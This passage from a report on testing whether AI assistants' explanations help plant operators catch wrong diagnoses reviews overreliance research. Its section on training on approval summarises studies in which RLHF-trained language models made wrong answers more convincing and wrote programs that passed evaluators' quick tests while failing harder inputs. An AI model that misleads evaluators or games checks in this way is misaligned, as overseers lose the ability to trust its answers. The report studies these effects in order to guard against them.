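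In Eiband and colleagues' version, 30 people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and whose least favorite food was salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. It gave one group real explanations of its calculations, another group empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and a third group none. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four out of ten people in each of the other two groups.

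With ten people in each group, the difference between zero and four could be due to chance (an exact test gives p of about .09). One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that the user would get the best result with the recommended meal, and people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result. They may have responded to that promise rather than to the presence of an explanation.

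Other evidence also suggests that an explanation doesn't always make people more likely to accept advice. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians who saw wrong advice with a placebo sentence chose about as well as those who saw wrong advice alone. The written maze directions did not increase overreliance. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A poor explanation may reduce trust as easily as increase it, but a supplier can't assume that it is harmless.

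Good arguments for wrong answers are a more serious problem, because language models produce them readily. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told language models to argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble", which was wrong according to the answer key, by saying that governments face many conflicts and challenges.

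Online workers rated how convincing a wrong answer was, choosing 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading an argument for it. The average rose by 0.57 with GPT-4's arguments, from 2.96 to 3.53, but by 0.06 with Claude's and 0.10 with GPT-3.5's. The workers rated GPT-4's arguments 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, even though all the arguments defended wrong answers.

These ratings are noisy. Before reading any argument, the workers who later saw Claude's and GPT-3.5's texts already rated the wrong answers 3.66 and 3.74 on average. Those averages differ from 2.96 by more than any argument shifted the ratings. The researchers also told the models to be convincing, an instruction that an assistant making an honest mistake hasn't been given. Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the arguments, and found selective evidence in 79 out of 100 of GPT-4's arguments but logical fallacies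 in only 11. A reader who checks only for false statements or bad logic will miss an argument that is wrong because it leaves out evidence.

### Training on approval

A model can learn to be convincing without being told to, if its training rewards convincing answers. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. If the raters miss certain errors, the training rewards answers that contain them.

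*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of RLHF training on two tasks, each with 250 questions. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and were shown a model's answer and its argument for it. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

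The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it when the training used ratings from people judging similar arguments. When it used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators misjudged 58.5% of one trained model's answers on the reading task, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

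The evaluators had three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. They could therefore check the argument only against the parts of the passage they found. The trained models picked out or invented supporting evidence, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of it.

The programming results show how training can teach a model to pass a sensible, quick check without doing the task any better. In a pilot study, the evaluators usually tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. After training, the model wrote more programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed on harder inputs. Its programs also became harder to read.

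Both models had only seven billion parameters, and programs that pass two simple tests are a crude target, so the figures can't be applied directly to larger assistants with richer training. But a supplier might well record which diagnoses the operators accept and use those records to train the pump assistant. An assessor should ask about this, because a display that exposed errors when the plant bought it may expose fewer afterwards.

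### One wrong diagnosis, justified three ways

The upstream valve has half closed, but the assistant in the control room diagnoses a clogged strainer and advises the operator to swap the pumps. A gauge measures the pressure drop across the strainer, and the drop is large when debris blocks the mesh. The following three texts, with invented readings, could each accompany this wrong diagnosis.

| Justification | What the operator finds |
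|---|---|
| "Strainers collect debris. As the mesh blocks, less water reaches the pump, so flow falls and the casing vibrates." | No reading to look up |
| "Inlet pressure is down from 1.4 to 0.9 bar, vibration is up from 2 to 6 mm/s, and the pressure drop across the strainer is 0.6 bar." | The first two readings are correct. The strainer gauge shows 0.1 bar, which is normal for a clean mesh |
| "Inlet pressure is down from 1.4 to 0.9 bar, vibration is up from 2 to 6 mm/s, and flow is down by a third." | All three readings are correct |

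The causal story is true of strainers in general, so the operator can agree with all of it and still not know whether this strainer has clogged. The story has not made that any easier to check, because they would still have to diagnose the pump themselves.

The operator can check the text that cites the strainer gauge in perhaps 20 seconds. The gauge reads 0.1 bar where the text gives 0.6, so the operator knows that the main evidence for a clogged strainer is missing, whether the assistant used an old value or made one up. If the text had misstated only the vibration, the operator would have learned that the assistant is unreliable with numbers, but not whether the strainer was clogged.

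Checking the last text against the instruments does not verify the diagnosis. A careful operator will find that all three readings match and may well feel surer of the diagnosis than before. But a half-closed valve would also lower the inlet pressure, shake the pump and reduce the flow.

Suppose that in past cases the strainer has caused this trouble three times as often as the valve, so the probability that it is at fault is 75%. If both faults produce the three cited readings equally often, the probability is still 75% after the operator confirms them, and ten more readings of the same sort would not change it. Now suppose that the strainer gauge reads normal in 95% of cases with a half-closed valve and in 5% of cases with a clogged strainer. If the operator checks the gauge and it reads normal, the odds go from 3 to 1 in favour of the strainer to about 6 to 1 in favour of the valve, and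 the strainer's probability falls to about 14%.

This can happen even when the assistant hides nothing. An assistant asked why the strainer has clogged will tend to list the readings that fit a clogged strainer, and the valve would produce most of those readings too.

### Questions an assessor can ask

An assessor can first check whether the explanation cites anything the operators can read for themselves, such as a named instrument, a log entry or a page of the manual. A statement like "the pattern is typical of a blockage" doesn't meet this test. The source should also be independent of the assistant, so a mechanical gauge beside the strainer is a better check than a screen fed by the assistant's own sensor.

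It matters just as much whether wrong advice would produce a visibly different explanation. In the mazes it always did, because a wrong path had to cross a wall. For the pump, an assessor can give the assistant the same readings, have it justify a diagnosis of a half-closed valve instead, and show both texts to an engineer. If the two texts cite the same readings and sound equally good, the explanation can't help an operator choose between the two faults. This test is harsh because a model told to defend a diagnosis may write a more persuasive case for it than it otherwise would. A gentler test is to list the most common faults, note which reading distinguishes each from the fault it most resembles, and count how often the assistant's explanations include that reading.

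The assessor should also find out what knowledge the operator has that the model lacks. It might be a fact, such as the fitter's work on the valve that morning, or the experience to recognise that 0.6 bar is far too high for a clean strainer. An operator with neither can confirm that a number matches the gauge but can't judge what it means. This may differ between shifts, because a trainee on nights may not know things that the day crew takes for granted.

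Finally, the assessor should time the check and compare it with the time available. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Suppose the process overheats six minutes after the flow starts to fail. The operator can check the strainer reading in seconds if it is on the main screen. But if the only gauge is beside the pump, an eight-minute walk away, the operator has to decide without it, even if the assistant cites the reading clearly. The assessor should measure the time in a drill with real operators and the other alarms sounding, because someone sitting quietly at a desk will check faster.

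## How to choose what to show and when

The simplest display gives the operator only the diagnosis and the recommended action. It takes the least time to read, and anything added to it should lead to better decisions. Most of the written rationales in the earlier experiments didn't, because they raised acceptance of right advice and usually of wrong advice too. If investigators need the assistant's reasons after an incident, the plant can log them without showing them to the operator during the decision. Logging alone may not satisfy Article 13 of the EU AI Act, though, because deployers must be able to interpret the output.

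### Links to evidence

Links to evidence have a better record than rationales. In Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, the links lowered acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones, although most people didn't open any.

Excerpts can also save time. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a long text, usually a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words. All of them could look through the story. Some also saw short excerpts supporting each answer and could click on one to jump to its place in the story. With the excerpts, workers were more accurate and took a median of 54 seconds, compared with 69 seconds with the story alone.

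The experiment included no AI advice, so it can't show how excerpts affect the acceptance of right and wrong advice. The excerpts also covered both answers, whereas an assistant that links only to the readings that fit its own diagnosis gives the operator much less evidence for checking that diagnosis.

People can miss an error even when the evidence against it is available. In a pilot study reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people evaluated a chatbot's recommendations. Only one person identified a factual error that contradicted a supporting source, while six identified a recommendation that broke a requirement stated in the task. For the pump assistant, showing the live strainer gauge reading beside the diagnosis is probably safer than putting it behind a link.

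### Arguments for and against

In the earlier experiments, dual explanations made people more cautious about all advice but hardly better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Research on debate, in which a person judges between two sides arguing for different answers, has produced both worse and better results.

Parrish and colleagues gave some workers the excerpts and an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer. These workers were no more accurate than those who saw only the excerpts, and their median time was three seconds longer. Workers who said they read the excerpts did better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

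The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because neither responded to the other. They added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a much better result with questions from the same collection. Two language models that could see the story each question was about argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in it. The judges, who couldn't see the story, chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

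Part of that 28-point gain must come simply from seeing quotations, since the comparison group had no information about the story. In a fairer comparison, judges could question a single model that argued for one answer, and that answer was right half the time. These judges were right 78% of the time, so hearing the other side added about ten points. In Parrish and colleagues' study, the comparison group already had the story and the excerpts, so the arguments had less to add.

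The judges also differed. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who explained their judgments well and agreed most with the others. Their debates could run to 900 words, or about four minutes of reading, while Parrish and colleagues' workers had 90 seconds for everything. These differences may matter more than the rebuttals. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judges were language models, and they were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Debate still beat a single adviser by nine points on both easy questions (82.5% against 73.5%) and hard ones (65.7% against 56.7%).

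Khan and colleagues also had language models judge arguments the researchers had selected for persuasiveness. More persuasive arguments made the judges less accurate when there was a single adviser, but more accurate when two advisers argued opposite sides, because the side defending the right answer gained more from being persuasive. If the same holds for people, an opposing argument could offset some of the harm from training an assistant on its users' approval.

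In all these experiments, one of the two answers was right. But a pump can have a third fault, and an operator could then spend four minutes reading a good debate about whether the strainer or the valve is at fault and end up repairing neither. Debate therefore suits decisions where the plausible answers are few and known and the operator has several minutes to read.

### A confidence figure

An operator can read a confidence figure in a second or two. The figure is calibrated if it matches the assistant's record, so that nine out of ten diagnoses given with 90% confidence are right. Misleading confidence labels can do harm, and even accurate ones did not help people tell right advice from wrong in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle experiment.

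In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle alone, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten puzzles. The label was appropriate for eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. It was misleading for seven, with high confidence for wrong advice or low confidence for right advice, and medium for the other five.

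Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the confidence label was high for right advice or low for wrong advice, but by only 2 points when the label was the reverse. High-confidence labels made people accept more wrong advice, and low-confidence labels made them reject more right advice. An index comparing how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it was 0.46 with a high-confidence label and 0.14 with a low-confidence one, where a higher figure means more harm. A similar index for rejecting right advice was 0.53 with high confidence and 5.96 with low confidence.

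Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, the label was accurate only eight times, barely better than a coin toss. People followed it anyway, and they rated confident advice as more useful. A supplier can't assume that operators will notice when a confidence figure means little.

The 20-point gain probably overstates how much a good confidence figure can help. Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if, on a single puzzle, it shows high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice, but even a well-calibrated assistant is sometimes confident and wrong. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty, and nobody saw the advice without a label.

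A calibrated confidence figure may be more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding what to accept. Suppose an assistant makes 900 diagnoses with high confidence, of which 18 are wrong, and 100 with low confidence, of which 32 are wrong. An operator who checks only the low-confidence diagnoses will look at 32 of the 50 wrong ones, for a tenth of the work of checking all 1,000. The other 18 wrong diagnoses will go unchecked.

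These figures are invented. A buyer should ask for real figures on how often the assistant was right at each level of confidence when diagnosing faults like the plant's.

### Making the operator commit or wait

Designers can also change when the advice appears. In a commit-first procedure, the operator must record a judgment before seeing the advice. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick decision and are meant to make the person think.

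Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three alternatives to showing AI advice immediately, with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others saw the same material only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

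The table shows the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced acceptance of the wrong ingredient by 16 points (p = .003). For the whole decision, including the replacement, acceptance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. When the AI was wrong, people who had gone through a forcing step still chose the right ingredient far less often than people with no AI.

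Overall accuracy hardly changed, so losses on right advice must have offset most of the gains on wrong advice. The published averages imply that people accepted the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the advice appeared immediately and 67% after a forcing step. By the break-even formula given earlier, this trade-off is worthwhile if accepting wrong advice is at least about as bad as rejecting right advice. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, accepting wrong advice would have to be about six times as bad. A plant could easily meet that condition if its operators responded as these workers did.

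The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to choose committing first over a 30-second wait. In other experiments, committing first gave limited protection. Chen, Gao and Liang's participants had already judged each candidate, but the displayed reasoning still swayed them. In Xu and colleagues' study of skin images, accuracy was similar whether people answered before or after seeing the advice.

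Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the dislike was mild. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system did not differ significantly. The correlations are a clearer reason for concern, because the more people trusted a design or wanted to use it, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. A supplier that drops a forcing step because users complain may be removing their protection against wrong advice.

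The benefit also varied from person to person. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking made the whole decision correctly 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without one. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the first choice, so they may differ in how far into the decision they kept up the extra thinking.

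An extra step before the advice can also make people less careful. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a response with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
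| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions moved the criterion c from 0 to about −0.38 but raised d' only from about 0.56 to 0.66. People also accepted mistakes more often in the part of the response that a question had been about. Some of the extra acceptance of correct responses was reasonable, since people's answers had made those responses fit their preferences better. But the questions also seem to have made people think the chatbot had understood them. If the pump assistant asks whether the pump has been noisy and then misdiagnoses it, an operator who answered could be less inclined to doubt the diagnosis. Unlike a forcing step, in which the operator has to make a judgment, these questions only collected information for the machine's judgment.

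### Explanations that change with trust

An explanation that helps a sceptical operator may harm a trusting one. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

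The researchers therefore built a display that changed with the user's trust. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Afterward, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the next piece of advice came with an explanation supporting it. If it was above 8, the advice came with reasons why it might be wrong. If it was from 5 to 8, the advice came with no explanation.

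Showing users reasons for doubt when their trust was high reduced their acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. Showing these reasons all the time was less useful, and in one setting it made trusting users do worse than they did with no explanation. People may stop reading warnings that appear with every piece of advice.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a reduction in inappropriate reliance of up to 38%. Inappropriate reliance is the share of right advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice that they accepted, or (1 − H) + F. It falls whenever the gap between H and F widens, so a reduction is good evidence that people became more selective. But the 38% comes from moments of low trust, when the display gave people reasons to believe the AI, so a supplier that quoted it as protection against wrong advice would be misusing it.

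The effect also appeared with a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was high, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. When trust was low, rejection of right advice fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. These figures are rough because each group had only 30 people.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses, but only with laypeople. Making trusting users wait ten seconds between seeing the advice and deciding reduced overreliance. Showing distrustful users a ten-second message that the AI was thinking before the advice appeared did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. Some of the benefit of the supporting explanations may also have come from a pause, because users who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.

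A plant would struggle to copy this display because it depends on users reporting their trust after every decision and learning immediately whether the advice was right. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from people's behaviour instead, but all were poor at detecting when trust was high or low. A display that changes with the user is also harder to assess, because two operators facing the same fault may see different texts.

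### Letting operators choose how much to see

Letting operators open an explanation when they want one might seem simpler. Someone who asks for it has presumably decided it is worth reading.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the vehicle-planning task described earlier, using 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. The Recommender was right 80% of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with the low-transparency display, 50 with the high-transparency display and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

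Students chose high transparency on only 41% of missions, although it did not make them wait longer. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often for missions where a mistake would cost them more money (40% against 37%). In the second experiment, almost a quarter of the students never chose it. An operator may likewise open the reasons when a diagnosis looks puzzling, but skip them when it looks obvious and would be dangerous if wrong.

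Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose the display than with either fixed display. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of right advice when they could choose, 92% with high transparency and 88% with low transparency. None of the displays significantly changed how often they rejected wrong advice. Students in that experiment also rated the workload higher when they could choose, perhaps because choosing was an extra decision.

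The researchers then pooled six of their group's experiments comparing fixed high and low transparency. High transparency made correct decisions faster, raised acceptance of right advice and improved discrimination. It didn't improve rejection of wrong advice, and it made people lean further toward agreeing. If a plant has a graph or reading that helps operators decide, these results favour displaying it by default, but they give no reason to expect that operators will catch more of the assistant's mistakes.

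### Fitting the display to the time available

The choice depends most on how long an independent check takes. If the strainer gauge is on the main screen, it is best to show its reading next to the diagnosis. The most useful forcing step is then one that includes the check, such as requiring the operator to enter the pressure drop before accepting the advice. This would take a few seconds and, unlike a blank pause, would direct attention to the relevant evidence.

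If the process will overheat before anyone can walk to the gauge and read it, a forcing step can make the operator think harder but can't supply the missing reading. The operator may also not have enough time to form a diagnosis alone, and any delay holds up right advice as well as wrong. None of the experiments on forcing steps tested an emergency. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, earlier work found that transparency doesn't make up for the effects of high time pressure either.

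In that situation, the plant needs an action that is safe whether the strainer or the valve is at fault, such as reducing the load while someone goes to read the gauge. Engineers should work out this action in advance so the assistant can display it next to the diagnosis. Moving the gauge reading to the main screen would be even better.

Sometimes no independent check exists, for example when the only relevant sensor is the one the assistant used. More text about that sensor's readings would add little. The operator's own judgment, recorded before the advice appears, is then the closest substitute, though a weak one. If there is time, a colleague who hasn't seen the advice could give a second judgment.

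The table applies the results to these three cases. It is a judgment, because none of the experiments took place in a control room.

| Option | A check takes seconds | A check takes longer than the time available | No independent check exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | Too little if a useful reading is available | Show it with an action that is safe under either fault | Reasonable for routine decisions |
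| Evidence beside the advice | Best choice; show the reading that separates the likely faults | Bring the reading to the main screen if possible | Nothing independent to show |
| Arguments for and against | Slower than the check | Too slow | Consider if there are few possible answers, several minutes to read, and wrong advice is very costly |
| Confidence figure, tested on similar faults | Use it to decide when to check further | If low, take the safe action | If low, ask a colleague |
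| Commit-first procedure | Have the operator enter the reading before accepting | Leave it out | Use it if time allows |
| Forced pause | Use it only if operators skip the check | Leave it out | Use a short one before actions that are hard to reverse |
| Explanations that change with trust | Not practical until trust can be measured reliably | Not practical | Not practical until trust can be measured reliably |
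| Detail on request | Suitable for background, but not for the key reading | Leave it for the review afterwards | Suitable for background |

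## How to test an assistant's explanations with deliberately wrong advice

A plant can test whether the pump assistant's explanations help operators catch its mistakes. It gives operators deliberately wrong diagnoses, some with the explanation and some without, and compares how many they accept in each case. The procedure below is for someone who must support or reject a supplier's claim that the explanations help. It assumes a training simulator, where a wrong decision does no harm.

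### Collecting and grading the wrong advice

The first step is to collect diagnoses that the assistant actually got wrong. Engineers can run the assistant on records of past faults whose cause the maintenance crew later confirmed. They should keep every wrong diagnosis with the text, readings and confidence figure exactly as an operator would have seen them. An assistant that is right 95% of the time has to diagnose about 800 past faults to produce 40 errors, so a plant may need records from other sites.

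It would be quicker to tell a language model to make mistakes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which GPT-4o Mini, instructed to give a false answer and make it as convincing as possible, attributes a heart sound to the wrong heart defect. But a deliberate error may lack the slips, such as a misquoted reading, that would help a reader spot an unintended one. Deliberate errors can fill gaps in the collection, but the assessor should score them separately.

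Next, engineers grade how hard each error is to catch. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes errors as easy to detect when they are visible and people need no specialised knowledge to spot them, like a spelling mistake in a word processor. A scale for the pump could run as follows.

| What the operator needs to catch the error | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the text | The explanation first reports a fall in inlet pressure and then reasons from a rise |
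| A glance at the main screen | The explanation puts the pressure drop across the strainer at 0.6 bar, but the gauge shows 0.1 |
| Knowledge that the text doesn't supply | Every reading is correct, but a half-closed valve would produce them too |
| More time than there is | Only a gauge eight minutes' walk away would settle it |

Two engineers should separately grade how easy each error is to spot, once from the diagnosis alone and once from the diagnosis with its explanation. The explanation is most likely to help where it makes the error easier to spot. If the two grades rarely differ, the test will probably show no protection against wrong advice, and the supplier may prefer to improve the explanation before anyone books the simulator.

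### Setting up the comparison

The participants should be the operators who will use the assistant, including any trainees who will work with it on shift. The assessor assigns them at random to see either the advice alone or the advice with its explanation. Each wrong diagnosis should go to equal numbers of people in both groups, so that one odd case can't favour either display.

Operators also need other work during the test. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people noticed far fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. So a short test with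 no other work would probably make operators look more vigilant than they are on shift.

A third group should diagnose the same faults without the assistant. If operators accept 60% of the wrong diagnoses, the assessor needs to know how often they would have found the real fault, such as a half-closed valve, on their own. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) counted a case as overreliance only if people without the AI had judged that item correctly.

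The unaided group also keeps researchers from blaming the assistant for errors people make because the cases are hard. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a fact-checking assistant on claims about which it was unsure. People who saw only the evidence it had found were right 79.3% of the time on claims the assistant judged correctly and 64.0% of the time on those it got wrong. Unaided people scored 71.3% and 61.5% on the same two sets. The evidence helped where the assistant was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong, so the aided group's lower score on the second set is not a sign of overreliance.

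Where possible, the assessor should also record each operator's diagnosis before the advice appears, although this step can change how people use the advice. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched mammograms before seeing a computer's cues missed fewer cancers than people who saw the cues immediately, and raised no more false alarms. If operators on shift won't have to give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, only some of the participants should do so in the test. For the others, the assessor can use the unaided group's answers in place of the missing first diagnoses.

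Before the first session, the assessor writes down what counts as acceptance. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can rely on one part of a language model's output and reject another. For example, an operator might switch to the standby pump but send someone to look at the valve before cleaning the strainer. In a safety test, taking the dangerous action should count as acceptance, so this operator would be recorded as accepting the diagnosis because they switched pumps.

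The assessor then calculates the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice under each display, along with d' and the break-even cost ratio. It is also worth logging whether operators looked at the strainer gauge and whether those who rejected a wrong diagnosis found the real fault. If an explanation fails the test, this log will show whether operators never looked at the gauge or looked and misread it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. They report that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly.

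### How often the advice should be wrong

If half the diagnoses are wrong, each operator will see plenty of wrong ones in a single session. But operators will notice how bad the assistant is and become more suspicious than they would be on shift. If 5% are wrong, their suspicion will be more realistic, but each of them has to work through about 160 diagnoses to see eight wrong ones.

Most of the evidence that rarity matters comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the share of targets that people missed rose from 10% to 30% to 40% or more just because targets became rare. They pooled 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets (1% to 30% of trials) and searches with targets on about half the trials. When targets were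 rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was there, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change, and professionals were not detectably less affected than novices.

The true shift may be smaller. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 results that met their criteria.

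For the pump assistant, a wrong diagnosis is the rare target, and accepting one is a miss. Suppose that in a test where half the diagnoses are wrong, operators accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If wrong diagnoses are rarer on shift, and this moves the operators' threshold half a standard deviation toward accepting with d' unchanged, they will accept 91% of right diagnoses and 60% of wrong ones. The test could compare two displays fairly but badly understate how much wrong advice operators would accept on shift. The half-standard-deviation change is invented, and judging a diagnosis is a different task from finding a gun in a suitcase.

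Research on automation complacency mostly finds that people monitor machines less than they should. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises studies that found complacency in both experts and novices, especially with highly reliable systems. In one of these studies, people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, concluded that complex tasks and long experience may severely impair the monitoring of a highly reliable system. However, an older air-traffic simulation for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, did not find that people detected conflicts between aircraft less efficiently when they had a computer aid that occasionally failed.

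The assessor should wait until the end of the test to tell operators whether the advice was right. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing had been there. When the advice is rarely wrong, feedback after each case would mostly confirm that operators had been right to accept it. Waiting until the end also matches conditions in the plant better.

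A reasonable compromise is to run the test twice. In the main comparison, about a quarter of the diagnoses can be wrong, and operators are told beforehand that the assistant makes mistakes. A smaller run at the assistant's real error rate, spread over ordinary training sessions, then gives a rough idea of how much more often operators accept wrong advice when errors are rare.

### How many operators the test needs

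Suppose operators accept 55% of wrong diagnoses when they see the advice alone, and the assessor wants to detect a rise to 65% with the explanation. The assessor also wants an 80% chance of finding a rise of that size if it exists (80% power), at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent wrong-advice trials in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.55)² ≈ 370

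A fall from 65% to 55% needs the same number. Trials with right advice don't count toward it, however many there are.

Several trials from one operator give less information than the same number from different people, because a trusting operator will tend to accept every wrong diagnosis. If each operator sees m wrong diagnoses and the correlation between one person's responses is r, the assessor has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With eight wrong diagnoses each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, so each group needs about 630 wrong-advice trials, or 80 operators.

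| Wrong diagnoses per operator | Wrong-advice trials per group | Operators per group | Total diagnoses per operator if 25% are wrong | Total if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 370 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 480 | 120 | 16 | 80 |
| 8 | 630 | 80 | 32 | 160 |
| 16 | 930 | 60 | 64 | 320 |

Longer sessions have diminishing returns, and even with unlimited diagnoses per operator, the test would need nearly 40 operators per group. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that should be checked in a pilot. If it were 0.3, the test would need about 145 operators per group with eight wrong diagnoses per operator.

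Few plants can spare 160 operators, and the unaided group would require more. If every operator uses both displays, with four wrong diagnoses on each, about 85 operators in total are enough for the main comparison. This assumes that people who trust one display trust the other to the same degree. An operator who catches an error with the first display may be more suspicious with the second, so half of the operators should start with each display.

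A much smaller study can support only a modest claim. Suppose the supplier reports that operators on a simulator saw 30 wrong diagnoses and accepted none. If the trials are independent, this result would occur about 4% of the time with a true wrong acceptance rate of 10%, and about 21% of the time with a rate of 5%. The 95% upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. To bring that limit below 1%, the supplier would need about 300 trials with no acceptances.

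The buyer also couldn't tell from that clean record whether the explanation had any effect unless another group had seen the same 30 diagnoses without it, since that group might have rejected them all too.

Small studies can also miss harm. With 20 operators per group and eight wrong diagnoses each, the 95% interval for the difference in wrong acceptance between the displays extends about 14 percentage points either way. A supplier could therefore truthfully report "no significant increase" even if the explanation had raised wrong acceptance by ten points.

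### Ways a test can mislead

Invented errors are often too obvious. If the assistant recommends something absurd, operators will reject it however it is presented, and the explanation will look harmless. An operator who catches an obvious error early may also reject later, subtler ones out of general distrust, and testers may wrongly credit the explanation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier work in which people thought a model less accurate if it made its errors on tasks described as easy.

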